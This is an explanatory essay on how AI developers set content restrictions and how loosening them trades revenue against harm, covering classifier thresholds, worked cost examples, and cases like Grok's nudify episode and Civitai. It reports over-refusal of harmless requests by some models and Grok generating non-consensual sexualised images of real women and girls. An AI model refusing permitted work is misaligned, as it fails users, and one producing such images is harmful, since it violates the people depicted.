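# How content restrictions on AI models trade off against commercial demand and user harm

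## What content restrictions are and how loosening them can pay or cost

A content restriction is any rule or mechanism that stops an AI model from producing certain text, images, audio or video. Every large developer of chatbots and image generators imposes some, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). They broadly agree on blocking extreme content, such as bomb-making instructions and sexual images of children, but differ over erotica, insults and violent fiction. Users usually notice a restriction through a refusal, a reply in which the model declines all or part of a request.

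Setting limits on a model's content is partly a business decision. Tight limits frustrate people whose requests were harmless and turn away customers who want sexual or offensive material. Loose limits allow more output that harms people, and the developer may then face lawsuits or bans and lose other customers.

### Where a restriction can act

Developers usually start from a written policy. OpenAI's policy on model behaviour is called the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates its hard rules from its defaults. Neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override a hard rule, such as the one covering help with making a bomb. A default applies unless someone asks for something else. The policy against abusive language is a default, so the model should generally agree to roast a user who asks for it. The Model Spec also covers excess caution.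 The model should write a business plan for a tobacco company when asked, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first demands an ethical justification. Separate usage policies set out what customers may do with the product.

Such policies can be hard to find. Researchers at the University of Chicago, led by Lan Gao, read the public policies of 14 generative AI tools. Most companies stated what they prohibit but often scattered the guidance across terms of service, FAQs and support pages. Few explained how to appeal.

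A policy has no effect until the developer builds it into the product, and much of that work happens in training. Developers filter the data the model learns from, then train it further on examples of good replies, including refusals, and on people's ratings of its answers. This gives the model a tendency to refuse, but the wording of a request can affect whether it does. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested models on groups of paraphrased requests and found that a model may accept one phrasing of a harmless request and reject another that means the same. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec, partly because no training process can cover everything users ask.

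The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before the user's first message, is quicker to change because editing it requires no retraining. A business that rents the model can add its own instructions, so a homework helper can avoid gore and a tool for crime novelists can allow it, as long as both stay within the hard rules. Changes to the system prompt are sensitive because a few lines can alter the model's behaviour for millions of people. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes through system messages or because of local laws.

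A classifier is a separate model that scores requests or outputs and blocks those above a set threshold. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for programmers who build on Gemini, explains how they can adjust this threshold. For harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, they can block most, some or few suspect items, or turn the filter off. The filter is off by default for recent Gemini models because Google relies on the model's own training for most uses. Nobody can turn off the protections against content that endangers children. OpenAI (2025) runs classifiers on text, images and audio in real time. It also uses human reviewers, as well as blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material.

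A system does not have to refuse a request that a classifier flags. In June 2026, Anthropic was passing some requests about building advanced AI from Claude Fable 5 to another model, Opus 4.8. After critics objected that users could not see the switch, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make every such fallback visible. Classifiers also cost money to run, even when they block nothing. Anthropic says an earlier version of its classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%.

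Finally, a developer can limit who gets the content. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. Rules like these depend on age assurance, the estimation or verification of a user's age. A developer can also reserve a feature for paying subscribers, whose payment details make them easier to identify, or switch it off in countries where the law forbids it.

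One request may pass through all of these layers, so a developer can loosen restrictions by rewriting a rule, retraining the model, deleting a line from the system prompt, raising a classifier's threshold or opening a feature to more people. The threshold is the easiest of these to reason about because it is a number.

### What a developer sells

AI developers have three main sources of income. Consumers pay monthly subscriptions. Businesses pay for company-wide accounts, or by use for access to the model through a programming interface (API). Advertisers pay to appear beside the answers. OpenAI now has all three. Its advertising business passed $1 billion in annualised revenue about 200 days after launch, according to *OpenAI广告业务上线约200天 年化营收规模突破10亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney. Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue, since the company told investors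 that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as reported in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic's biggest customers, by contrast, are companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

The mix of revenue sources matters because a refusal affects each one differently. On the API, a blocked request can mean a lost sale of a fraction of a cent or more. A subscriber has already paid for the month, so refusals cost the developer money only later, if enough of them lead the subscriber to cancel. With advertising, a refusal reduces the time the user spends seeing ads. Customers also differ in the limits they want. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website will not ask for the same limits as someone who pays for uncensored role-play.

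### Two errors and one threshold

A restriction can fail through over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, or through harmful compliance, which means fulfilling a request the model should have refused. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measures over-refusal as the probability of a refusal given a harmless prompt, and harmful compliance as the probability of unsafe output given a harmful one. Its audit of 21 openly downloadable models found both. Meta's Llama-3-8B refused to give guidance on creating a site for debatable content with a focus on free speech. A small DeepSeek model produced a list of benefits when asked why pregnant women should let their partners make decisions for them.

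Both errors arise because harmful and harmless requests can look alike to a classifier. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports some of the scores that one such classifier, Jev, gave to test questions on a scale from 0 to 1. A question about how best to choke an opponent in judo scored 0.88, while one about where to find people to shoot scored 0.78. Any threshold high enough to allow the judo question would also allow the one about shooting people. A plain question about what suicide is scored 0.59, and one about how to snipe a local politician scored 0.47. With the threshold at 0.5, Jev blocks the harmless question about suicide and allows the one about sniping a politician.

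Moving the threshold changes which mistakes the filter makes but doesn't fix the ordering. Lowering it enough to block the sniper request also blocks every harmless request that scored just above it, while raising it enough to allow the question about suicide also allows every harmful request that scored just below that question. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's results, with the filter set at 0.5 in front of a small model, the share of harmful prompts that got some kind of answer fell from 73.2% to 2.4%, and the share of safe prompts refused rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. An operator can usually change the threshold without retraining anything, as *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) points out for a detector that screens requests combining text and images.

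This trade-off holds within one system at one time, but not across systems. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two error rates among their 21 models, and some models did well on both. A better classifier can therefore reduce both errors, though its operator still has to choose a threshold.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 5,000 are harmful. The developer can choose between two settings of the same classifier.

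| | Strict setting | Loose setting | Effect of loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests blocked | 95% | 70% | |
| Harmful outputs | 250 | 1,500 | 1,250 more |
| Share of harmless requests refused | 3% | 0.3% | |
| Wrong refusals | 29,850 | 2,985 | 26,865 fewer |

Loosening the restrictions recovers 26,865 harmless answers and adds 1,250 harmful outputs, or about 21.5 recovered answers for each added harmful output. If each recovered answer earns the developer 1 cent, loosening pays unless the added harmful outputs cost the developer more than about 21.5 cents each on average.

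In general, the break-even cost of a harmful output equals the value of one recovered answer times the number of recovered answers, divided by the number of added harmful outputs. Each of these inputs can change the result substantially.

The value of 1 cent is the most uncertain of these figures. For a subscription service, it might represent one lost $20 monthly payment per 2,000 wrong refusals. If users stay despite refusals, the value approaches zero, and so does the break-even cost. If refusals make them switch permanently to a rival, the value could be many times higher.

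The share of harmful requests matters as much. If both settings stay the same but 50,000 of the million requests are harmful, the break-even cost drops to about 2 cents. With only 500, it rises to about $2.16. So a threshold that makes sense for an office assistant may be a poor choice for an image generator that people use to undress strangers in photographs. Loosening can also attract new requests. If word gets round and the number of harmful requests doubles to 10,000, the loose setting lets through 3,000 harmful outputs, 2,750 more than the strict setting did before. The break-even cost then falls to just under 10 cents, unless the new reputation also brings in enough harmless business to make up for it.

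The percentages depend on the classifier's quality, and the invented strict setting assumes a better classifier than at least one recent test found. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) caught 78.6% of harmful requests with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe ones, and the next best model caught 66.1%.

Harmful outputs also vary widely in cost, which an average of 21.5 cents obscures. Most cost the developer nothing because nobody complains, but a few may cost a great deal. At $268.65 per million requests, a single legal settlement of $1 million would wipe out the gain from about 3.7 billion requests. Classifiers may not help avoid the expensive cases. Google warns programmers that its filters act on the probability that content is unsafe, not on how severe the harm would be, so a mild but obvious violation may score higher than a grave but ambiguous one. A developer who raises the threshold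 knows roughly how many more harmful outputs to expect, but much less about which ones they will be.

### Harm that earns money and harm that others bear

The example counts revenue only from harmless answers, but some users also pay for harmful ones. If each harmful output also brings in 1 cent, the break-even cost rises only slightly, from 21.5 to 22.5 cents. If people subscribe or buy credits to get the forbidden material, and each such output brings in 50 cents, the break-even cost rises to 71.5 cents. The developer then has a reason to loosen restrictions even if no harmless user cares about refusals. Commercial demand and harm are most closely linked in this case, because customers are paying for the output that does the damage.

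The other complication is that the sum above includes only what the developer gains and loses. It leaves out external harm, meaning harm to people other than the developer and the user who made the request. For example, a woman whose face a stranger puts on a pornographic image is neither a customer nor a supplier, so she has no business to withdraw from the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses non-consensual intimate images (sexualised pictures of a real person made or shared without that person's consent) as its example of this gap. It argues that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

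In another invented example, each added harmful output costs the developer 5 cents on average and costs other people $5. Loosening restrictions then earns the developer about $206 per million requests and costs outsiders $6,250. If each answer that the tighter restrictions would have blocked is worth 10 cents more to users than they pay, users gain about $2,700, and loosening does more harm than good overall. If each is worth 25 cents more, users gain about $6,700, and loosening does slightly more good than harm. The developer's profit is a poor guide to the overall effect in both cases because it leaves out most of the benefit and most of the harm.

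Harm to the user who made the request is a separate category. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager harms the developer's own customer, and the developer may bear no cost from this either until the family sues.

Harm to others affects a developer's decisions mainly through law and reputation. The developer can lose money through fines, damages and bans, or when advertisers and business customers leave after a scandal. OpenAI lists maintaining its "license to operate" among the three goals behind the Model Spec. SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026 and has since renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. Gizmodo reported that SpaceX warned investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry regulatory and reputational risks. According to The Jerusalem Post, SpaceX also warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive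 imagery. A company's legal form can also make it consider harm to others, though the effect is weaker. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its filing to sell shares to the public, states that as a public benefit corporation the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. This duty does not set a price for each injury.

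Even when there is a penalty, it may fall on a different company from the one that trained the model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes a market in which one provider supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice or insults someone, the agency loses reputation or pays the penalty. The agencies will therefore pay more for a safer model, but the provider receives only part of the benefit through its fees, so it may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. In Tsoy's analysis, a legal minimum raises safety spending, but a strict one cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

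Tsoy's result concerns everyday errors, not catastrophes. It addresses how much to spend on safety training, which in Tsoy's model never makes the product less useful. Choosing a classifier's threshold is a different decision, because every gain in safety also blocks some harmless answers. The developer's finances affect both decisions. A company that bears little of the harm has little reason to buy a better classifier and a strong reason to run the one it has at a loose setting.

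## The case for looser limits

People who want looser limits argue that adults should decide for themselves what to read and write, that refusing contested questions amounts to taking sides, and that a strict developer loses customers without keeping the material out of circulation. They seldom point to the developer's profit, and the first two arguments would hold even if looser limits earned nothing. The third is meant to persuade even people who dislike the material.

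### Adults and their own choices

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), made the autonomy argument in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He wrote that the company's internal phrase was "Treat our adult users like adults", meaning that they should have as much freedom as possible without causing harm or "undermining anyone else's freedom". In his examples, ChatGPT should not flirt much by default but should do so if an adult asks, and it should not explain how to commit suicide but should help an adult write a story that depicts suicide.

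A month later, in October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, a plan OpenAI later dropped. He said the existing restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users" (Kanchwala, 2025, *'We Are Not The Elected Moral Police Of The World'*). When critics attacked the plan, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the change to R-rated films, which society lets adults but not children watch. In the same post, he called users' freedom "an important part of our mission" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

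No one elected OpenAI, but its preferences about sex scenes or swearing can restrict hundreds of millions of adults who have done nothing wrong. A novelist whose chapter the model refuses to finish often has no clear way to appeal.

OpenAI applies the same thinking in its Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) defines intellectual freedom as the idea that AI should let people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". Under this principle, no idea is off limits for discussion, provided the model does no significant harm to the user or anyone else. In March 2026 OpenAI also argued against training models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

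The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised the document around five values, including minimising harm and facilitating human agency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. According to a new passage he quotes, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it.

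OpenAI's written rules on sex were stricter than Altman's posts suggested. The Model Spec that OpenAI published on 27 October 2025, about two weeks after his announcement, still required the model to decline an explicit story about two people having sex on a train and offer a non-graphic version. In a note beside the rule, OpenAI acknowledged that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode" and said it was exploring one but would not allow sexual deepfakes or revenge porn.

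The autonomy argument stops roughly at that hard line. An adult who asks for an erotic story about invented characters makes a choice that mainly affects himself, but if he asks for a picture of a colleague undressed, he is choosing for her as well. Altman's own wording excludes the second request, because it doesn't extend to infringing on other people's freedom. His comparison with films excludes it too, since the actors in an R-rated film agreed to appear in it. Autonomy is therefore a good argument for allowing consenting adults to generate erotic fiction, but not for allowing sexual images of people who never consented.

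Some critics also doubt that a user's choice is enough to justify looser limits. The investor Mark Cuban did not believe OpenAI could keep children out, and was unsure whether the product would psychologically damage young adults. The Republican politician Vivek Ramaswamy objected to designing AI "to sexually or emotionally manipulate humans". Altman had expressed a somewhat similar view in August 2025, when he said he was proud that OpenAI had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar". He said some short-term moves would "really juice growth or revenue" but be badly out of line with the company's long-term goal. An appeal to free choice is weaker when the seller profits from more use and the product, unlike an R-rated film, has no fixed length and can respond to users in ways that influence what they want next.

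### Refusals that take sides

The neutrality argument mainly concerns politics and other contested subjects. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI calls the refusal to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", arguing that silence endorses the accepted account. In one example, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. The model violates the spec if it declines, or if it describes the square's cultural importance but leaves out the 1989 massacre.

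Avoiding a subject is more serious for a popular chatbot than for an editor, whose choice affects only one newspaper, because the chatbot gives the same evasive answer to everyone who asks. An earlier version of the Model Spec, quoted in Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won't censor viewpoints*, warned that avoiding topics could "shut out some viewpoints from public life".

xAI, which Elon Musk founded, made neutrality of this kind a selling point. When it launched Grok in November 2023, it promised that the chatbot would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Launches X's AI Tool Grok, a 'Rebellious' Rival to ChatGPT*. Fortune (2023) tried the comparison by asking ChatGPT what it would decline. The reply listed political bias or propaganda, conspiracy theories and "nonsensical content". Chatbots often describe their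 own rules badly, so this is weak evidence of what ChatGPT actually refused. But a user who read that reply could reasonably have gone looking for another chatbot.

The best-known example for critics of cautious AI dates from February 2024, when Google let people use Gemini to generate pictures of people. Users soon posted pictures that showed German soldiers of the Second World War as Black or Asian. Some also reported that Gemini would not generate pictures of white people but would generate pictures of other races. Google turned off all pictures of people on 22 February.

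Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the next day that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that some responses had offended users and shown bias, which he called "completely unacceptable". On 26 February, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by more than 4%, which cut its market value by about $90 billion.

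The episode shows that a developer can lose trust by trying to be careful, but it's less clear that users were reacting to the restrictions themselves. Much of the anger concerned pictures that Gemini did draw, with a slant nobody had asked for, and a one-day fall in a share price can have several causes. When Google brought back pictures of people in August 2024, to paying subscribers first, it continued to bar photorealistic images of identifiable individuals, depictions of children and sexual scenes. So Google tried to correct the slant and the excess caution while keeping firm limits on the most sensitive pictures.

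Musk took the argument further in January 2026. Users of his social network X had been using Grok to undress women and girls in photographs, and the British government was threatening to block the site. Musk replied that ministers "want any excuse for censorship", as Fortune (2026) reported. According to Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, he was pointing to claims that other AI programs also made pictures of women in bikinis, though not sexualised ones. He was accusing politicians who disliked X of singling it out for something its rivals also did.

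The Free Speech Union, a campaign group in New Zealand, made a better version of the case in *UK threat to ban X reveals how safety rhetoric becomes censorship infrastructure* (2026). It warned that online safety regulation quickly moves from restricting illegal content to silencing entire platforms. This concern about the remedy is real, because blocking X would have cut off many people who had never asked Grok to alter a photograph.

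If rival models also undressed real women in pictures, that would be a reason to enforce the rule against them as well. It would not show that Grok should have made the pictures. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, answered Musk in a post that "Free speech is not the freedom to violate consent" (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Starmer stands by possible X ban despite threats from US*, 2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy Is Another Example of the Need for International* (2026) describes Grok as the only mainstream model marketed specifically as sexually permissive.

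A ban on digitally undressing strangers in photos also takes no side in any debate, because it protects people whatever their politics. Neutrality is a strong reason to answer the question about Tiananmen Square and to apply every rule evenly, but it has little bearing on rules that don't depend on anyone's opinions. Removing refusals doesn't make a model neutral either, because the model can still slant its answers.

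### Customers who go elsewhere

The competition argument is that a user who is refused still wants the material, and somebody else will supply it. OpenAI relies on this reasoning when it lets businesses that build on its models set their own rules, because it expects those that restrict their users too much to be "less competitive in an open market". OpenAI faces the same competitive pressure when it restricts its own models.

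Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, discussed OpenAI's erotica plan with Nolan (2025) for *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*. She thought the company had seen "a strong demand signal from users". She said it might be trying to keep its users while drawing others away from specialised services such as Replika, an app that sells AI companions. xAI had already added a highly sexualised anime character called Ani to Grok.

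Demand exists, though its size is hard to measure. Nolan cites the investment firm Ark Invest, which found that adult-focused AI platforms had taken 14.5% of a market that OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year earlier. Ark invests in technology companies, so it has an interest in high estimates. In a survey of 1,012 American adults by Vantage Point Counseling Services, nearly one in three reported at least one intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute found that about one in five had chatted with an AI to simulate a romantic partner. The surveys measure romance more than erotica, and they don't show how many people would pay for erotica or abandon a chatbot that refused to provide it.

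### The home-video precedent

Supporters of the competition argument can also cite history. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* notes that adult entertainment companies were early users of online payment and subscriptions. It also repeats a popular story that JVC's VHS video format beat Sony's Betamax partly because Sony restricted adult content. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Would Like Us All to Be Grown-Ups* speculates that Altman might want a second home-video boom to raise cash. OpenAI expected to spend about $115 billion more than it took in by 2029, and some analysts valued the porn industry at close to $200 billion.

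The story that pornography decided VHS's victory over Betamax doesn't hold up well. Betamax went on sale in 1975 with tapes that held one hour, too short for a feature film. VHS followed in 1976 with two hours, and a version for the American market soon offered four. JVC also licensed VHS widely, above all to Matsushita, which could build recorders in huge numbers and supplied them to the American company RCA. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (1992), by the business historians Michael Cusumano, Yiorgos Mylonadis and Richard Rosenbloom, attributes the outcome mainly to these alliances and to mass production. VHS overtook Betamax in 1978, when most owners used their recorders to tape television and video rental was only beginning to spread. Sony could not control what people recorded at home, and adult films came out on Betamax as well.

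There is better support for the historian Jonathan Coopersmith's more modest claim that adult tapes gave some people a reason to buy a video recorder when the Hollywood studios were still wary of home video. But the tapes helped the home video market as a whole, and chatbots don't need the same help, since ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users while it generally refused to write explicit erotica.

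The companies' positions differ too. Sony sold a machine that copied what other people had filmed, and in 1984 the US Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for copyright infringement by viewers who taped programmes. An AI developer's own system produces the story or picture, so the developer can much less easily treat the content as someone else's responsibility.

Even if demand is large, the biggest developers may not profit from it. Tracey Follows, a futurist, told Axios she expects them to stay out and smaller companies to build "the equivalent of an OnlyFans but in the AI space". If she is right, a strict developer will lose some business, but its other customers and investors may prefer that it not have that business.

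### Open-weight models and one-click use

The claim that strictness achieves nothing depends mostly on open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Many of these models refuse some requests, but the owner of a copy can retrain it to stop refusing, and no company's classifier filters the output. When OpenAI revised its Model Spec in 2025, a reader named Michael Roe told Mowshowitz, "We all have models that will tell us whatever we ask for."

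How much this weakens the case for restrictions depends on who switches. In the invented example from the previous section, loosening added 1,250 harmful outputs per million requests, which cost outsiders $6,250, and it gave users about $2,700 in benefits. If four in five people whose harmful requests are blocked under the strict setting get the same output elsewhere, loosening adds only 250 harmful outputs to the world. The cost to outsiders falls to $1,250, which is less than the benefit to users.

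But if four in five harmless users also get their answer from another model, loosening the limits is worth only about $540 to users and again does more harm than good. The argument holds only if people with harmful requests switch models more readily than everyone else. That is plausible for an experienced abuser who already has the software, but much less so for a teenager acting on a whim.

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz replied to Roe that people exaggerated how close open models were to closed ones, and that a developer should want its own model not to cause harm whatever others release. Open models are now some months behind, which matters for a request such as help with hacking. The gap matters very little for an erotic story or a faked nude, which an older model can produce, so a reply to Roe on sexual content needs an argument that doesn't depend on ability.

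The better reply is that Grok made these images easier to create and gave them an audience. Someone who wants to undress a stranger with an open-weight model must find and install it, own or rent a powerful graphics card, save her photograph, and then find somewhere to post the result. On X, the same person could type a short request under her picture, and Grok would post the altered version as a public reply that she and her followers might see. Image models that people could run without filters had been available since 2022, yet it was Grok's use inside X that Reuters called a "mass digital undressing spree", as quoted by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The timing suggests that convenience created many of those requests rather than just moving them from other tools.

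Dedicated "nudify" apps also require no technical skill, so a person whom Grok refuses can still use one, and some of the harm would move elsewhere. But he has to look for the app, and it does not give him an audience that is already viewing the woman's photograph.

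## The case for keeping limits

People who want to keep limits disagree about what happens to a developer that drops them. Some expect it to lose money, because business customers, advertisers, app stores and payment firms avoid risky products. If they are right, most developers will restrain themselves without being required to. Others think it will often make money, so the law has to intervene to stop careful developers from losing business to careless ones.

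### Restraint as good business

Microsoft had given OpenAI $13 billion in money and computing power, but it declined to follow OpenAI into erotica. On 23 October 2025, just over a week after Altman announced the plan to allow it in ChatGPT, the head of Microsoft's AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, told a conference in California that simulated erotica was "just not a service we're going to provide". *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that Suleyman expected other companies to build it and called the drift towards sexbots "very dangerous". His objection was moral rather than commercial, but refusing cost Microsoft little revenue, since it sells largely to employers and few of them would pay extra for an office assistant that can write erotica.

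Anthropic, whose biggest customers are companies, bans sexually explicit material for everyone. Its *Usage Policy* forbids users to depict or request sex acts, generate content about fetishes or fantasies, or engage in erotic chats. The ban also covers businesses that build on Claude and their customers, so nobody may use Claude to run an erotic role-play app. Other rules in the policy are more flexible. Security researchers and life scientists can apply for adjusted filters, though Anthropic lists no such programme for novelists. Anthropic may also agree different restrictions with some government customers.

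Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified in December 2024, prohibits sexually explicit content, such as material "created for the purpose of pornography or sexual gratification". Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work. This wording is more favorable to novelists than Anthropic's, but it doesn't entitle them to an exception. Programmers can turn off Gemini's filter for sexual content, but the policy still applies when they do.

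A written ban doesn't guarantee that a product will enforce it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites Wired's reporting that people had used both ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photographs down to bikinis. Still, the policies show that two of the largest developers don't consider the erotica business worth the trouble.

Allowing erotica could also drive away customers who would never see it. Mark Cuban told Sam Altman that OpenAI's plan would "backfire. Hard", because parents who didn't trust the age checks would push their children towards rival chatbots.

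Looser limits are also harder to enforce. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies technology policy at Stanford, told Business Insider (2025) that a developer without a hard line has "a more complex problem with more gray areas". If a model never generates nudes, nobody has to decide whether a nude depicts a real woman or someone who looks under 18. Some workers at xAI, which designed Grok to be provocative, told Business Insider that they had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material in their work.

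Advertisers also set limits. Google places ads on other companies' websites and apps, and its *Sexually explicit content* policy for those publishers bars graphic sexual text as well as images. It also bars promoting deepfake pornography, including by comparing the services that make it. A small developer therefore could not fund free erotic chats with Google's ads. OpenAI sells its own advertising, so it doesn't need Google's, but it would still have to find brands willing to appear beside such chats.

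### App stores

Apple and Google control which apps most people can install on their phones. In January 2026, while X users were using Grok to undress women and children in images, Senator Ron Wyden and two colleagues asked both companies to remove X and Grok from their stores. Both apps stayed in the stores, but Apple privately pressured xAI. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes a letter from Apple to the senators, which NBC News obtained. Apple found xAI's first fix inadequate, rejected the update and warned that it could remove the app. According to the letter as quoted by MacTech (2026), X had "substantially resolved its violations" by then, but Grok had not. Apple accepted a later version.

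This is good evidence that an app store can make a large developer change its product, but weaker evidence that developers should fear removal, since Apple kept Grok in its store throughout and the public learned of the threat only in April.

The stores have done worse with smaller apps. Both ban apps for nudification, the use of AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear undressed. But in April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified 18 such apps on Apple's store and 20 on Google's. PetaPixel's *Apple and Google Direct Users to AI ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) cites an analytics firm's estimates that the apps had been downloaded 483 million times and had earned more than $122 million in total. Some of the apps did not advertise nudification, so many of those downloads may have been for something else. According to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite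 Policies Against Them* (2026), the stores also ran ads for similar apps.

The problem remained in November, when the same three senators wrote to Apple and Google again. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) describes a common trick in which an app passes review without nudification tools and its maker adds them in an update. MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026) reports that Apple disputed the senators' claim that teenagers could still get such apps.

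The stores take a cut of what apps earn, usually no more than 30%, so they have some financial reason to tolerate nudify apps. On the $122 million estimate, that cut would total about $37 million over the apps' whole lifetime, a trivial sum for Apple or Google. The cost and difficulty of checking every update probably explain lax enforcement better than greed does. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, puts the two companies' revenue from nudify apps at $3.9 billion, about 32 times the estimate for the apps' own earnings. Sherman campaigns against such apps and counts Grok among them. Including Grok may explain much of the gap, since most of what people pay for Grok has nothing to do with undressing anyone.

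### Payment firms and Civitai

Payment firms have gone further than the app stores. The best-documented case is Civitai, a site where people share image models and pay to generate pictures with them. Civitai (2025) told its users that payment processors had given it an ultimatum that January to remove all sexual material or lose the ability to take payments.

Civitai tried to compromise with its card processor. It banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, guns pointed at people and several fetishes, and it stopped creators earning money from the likenesses of real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The processor withdrew anyway on 22 May 2025, a day earlier than planned. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* told users that the processor considered the site "still outside their comfort zone". The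 company would not reverse the new bans, because specialist processors required them before they would talk. Civitai then banned all models designed to imitate real people, which 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes to payment pressure and new laws.

The number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Losing card payments probably caused most of the drop, though some customers may have left because of the bans. In October Civitai opened a separate site, Civitai Green, which has no sexual content and takes cards. The main site kept its sexual material and did not take cards. Civitai won back card payments, and in a later post it credited its moderation, which it said had become "a competitive advantage, not just a cost center", though a company might be expected to say that about its own moderation.

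Civitai's experience may not carry over to the largest developers. A processor loses little business by dropping a site with 30,000 paying customers, but OpenAI takes in $10 billion a quarter, so payment firms would be much more reluctant to cut off ChatGPT.

The ban also did not get rid of the models. Before it took effect, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai and found that 33,804, about 15%, were add-ons for copying a real person's likeness. Users later uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, another site for sharing AI models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is roughly a seventh of the earlier count, so the ban probably made most of them harder to find, though anyone who had already downloaded one still has it.

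### When loosening pays

All these penalties work only if the company has some other business to protect. The second group of supporters doubts that such companies will act often enough, because so much of the harm falls on people other than the developer and its customers, while a developer that refuses to make a faked nude loses a sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes similar pressure on testing, where a developer that delays a model to test it further may lose market share to a less cautious one.

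*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test questions that put AI models in strategic situations, includes a similar case in which two AI companies must each decide whether to enforce strict safeguards or quietly loosen them. A company does best if it alone loosens them, because it gains profitable customers while its rival still blocks many of the worst ones. It does worst if only its rival loosens them.

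In an invented example, two developers, A and B, each earn $10 million a year from ordinary customers. Another group would pay a total of $6 million a year for sexual pictures of real people. They go to whichever developer allows such pictures, and split evenly if both do. If only one developer loosens its limits, it also takes $2 million of ordinary business from the other, from people tired of refusals. Loosening costs a developer $4 million a year in lost advertisers, extra moderation and legal bills (SpaceX has set money aside for litigation, and several US states have sued OpenAI). The pictures do $20 million of harm to the people in them, whoever supplies them.

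| Annual profit or harm, in $ million | B stays strict | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| A stays strict | A 10, B 10, outsiders 0 | A 8, B 14, outsiders −20 |
| A loosens | A 14, B 8, outsiders −20 | A 9, B 9, outsiders −20 |

If B stays strict, A earns 14 by loosening and 10 by staying strict. If B loosens, A earns 9 by loosening and 8 by staying strict. So A loosens whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each earns 9 although each would have earned 10 if both had stayed strict.

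The harm is the same whether one developer loosens its limits or both do. If B loosens its limits, A's refusals protect nobody, because the same customers will get the same pictures from B. The same is true of B's refusals if A loosens. Yet if both loosen, together they cause all $20 million of the harm. This is the weak point in the argument that strictness achieves nothing because somebody else will supply the material.

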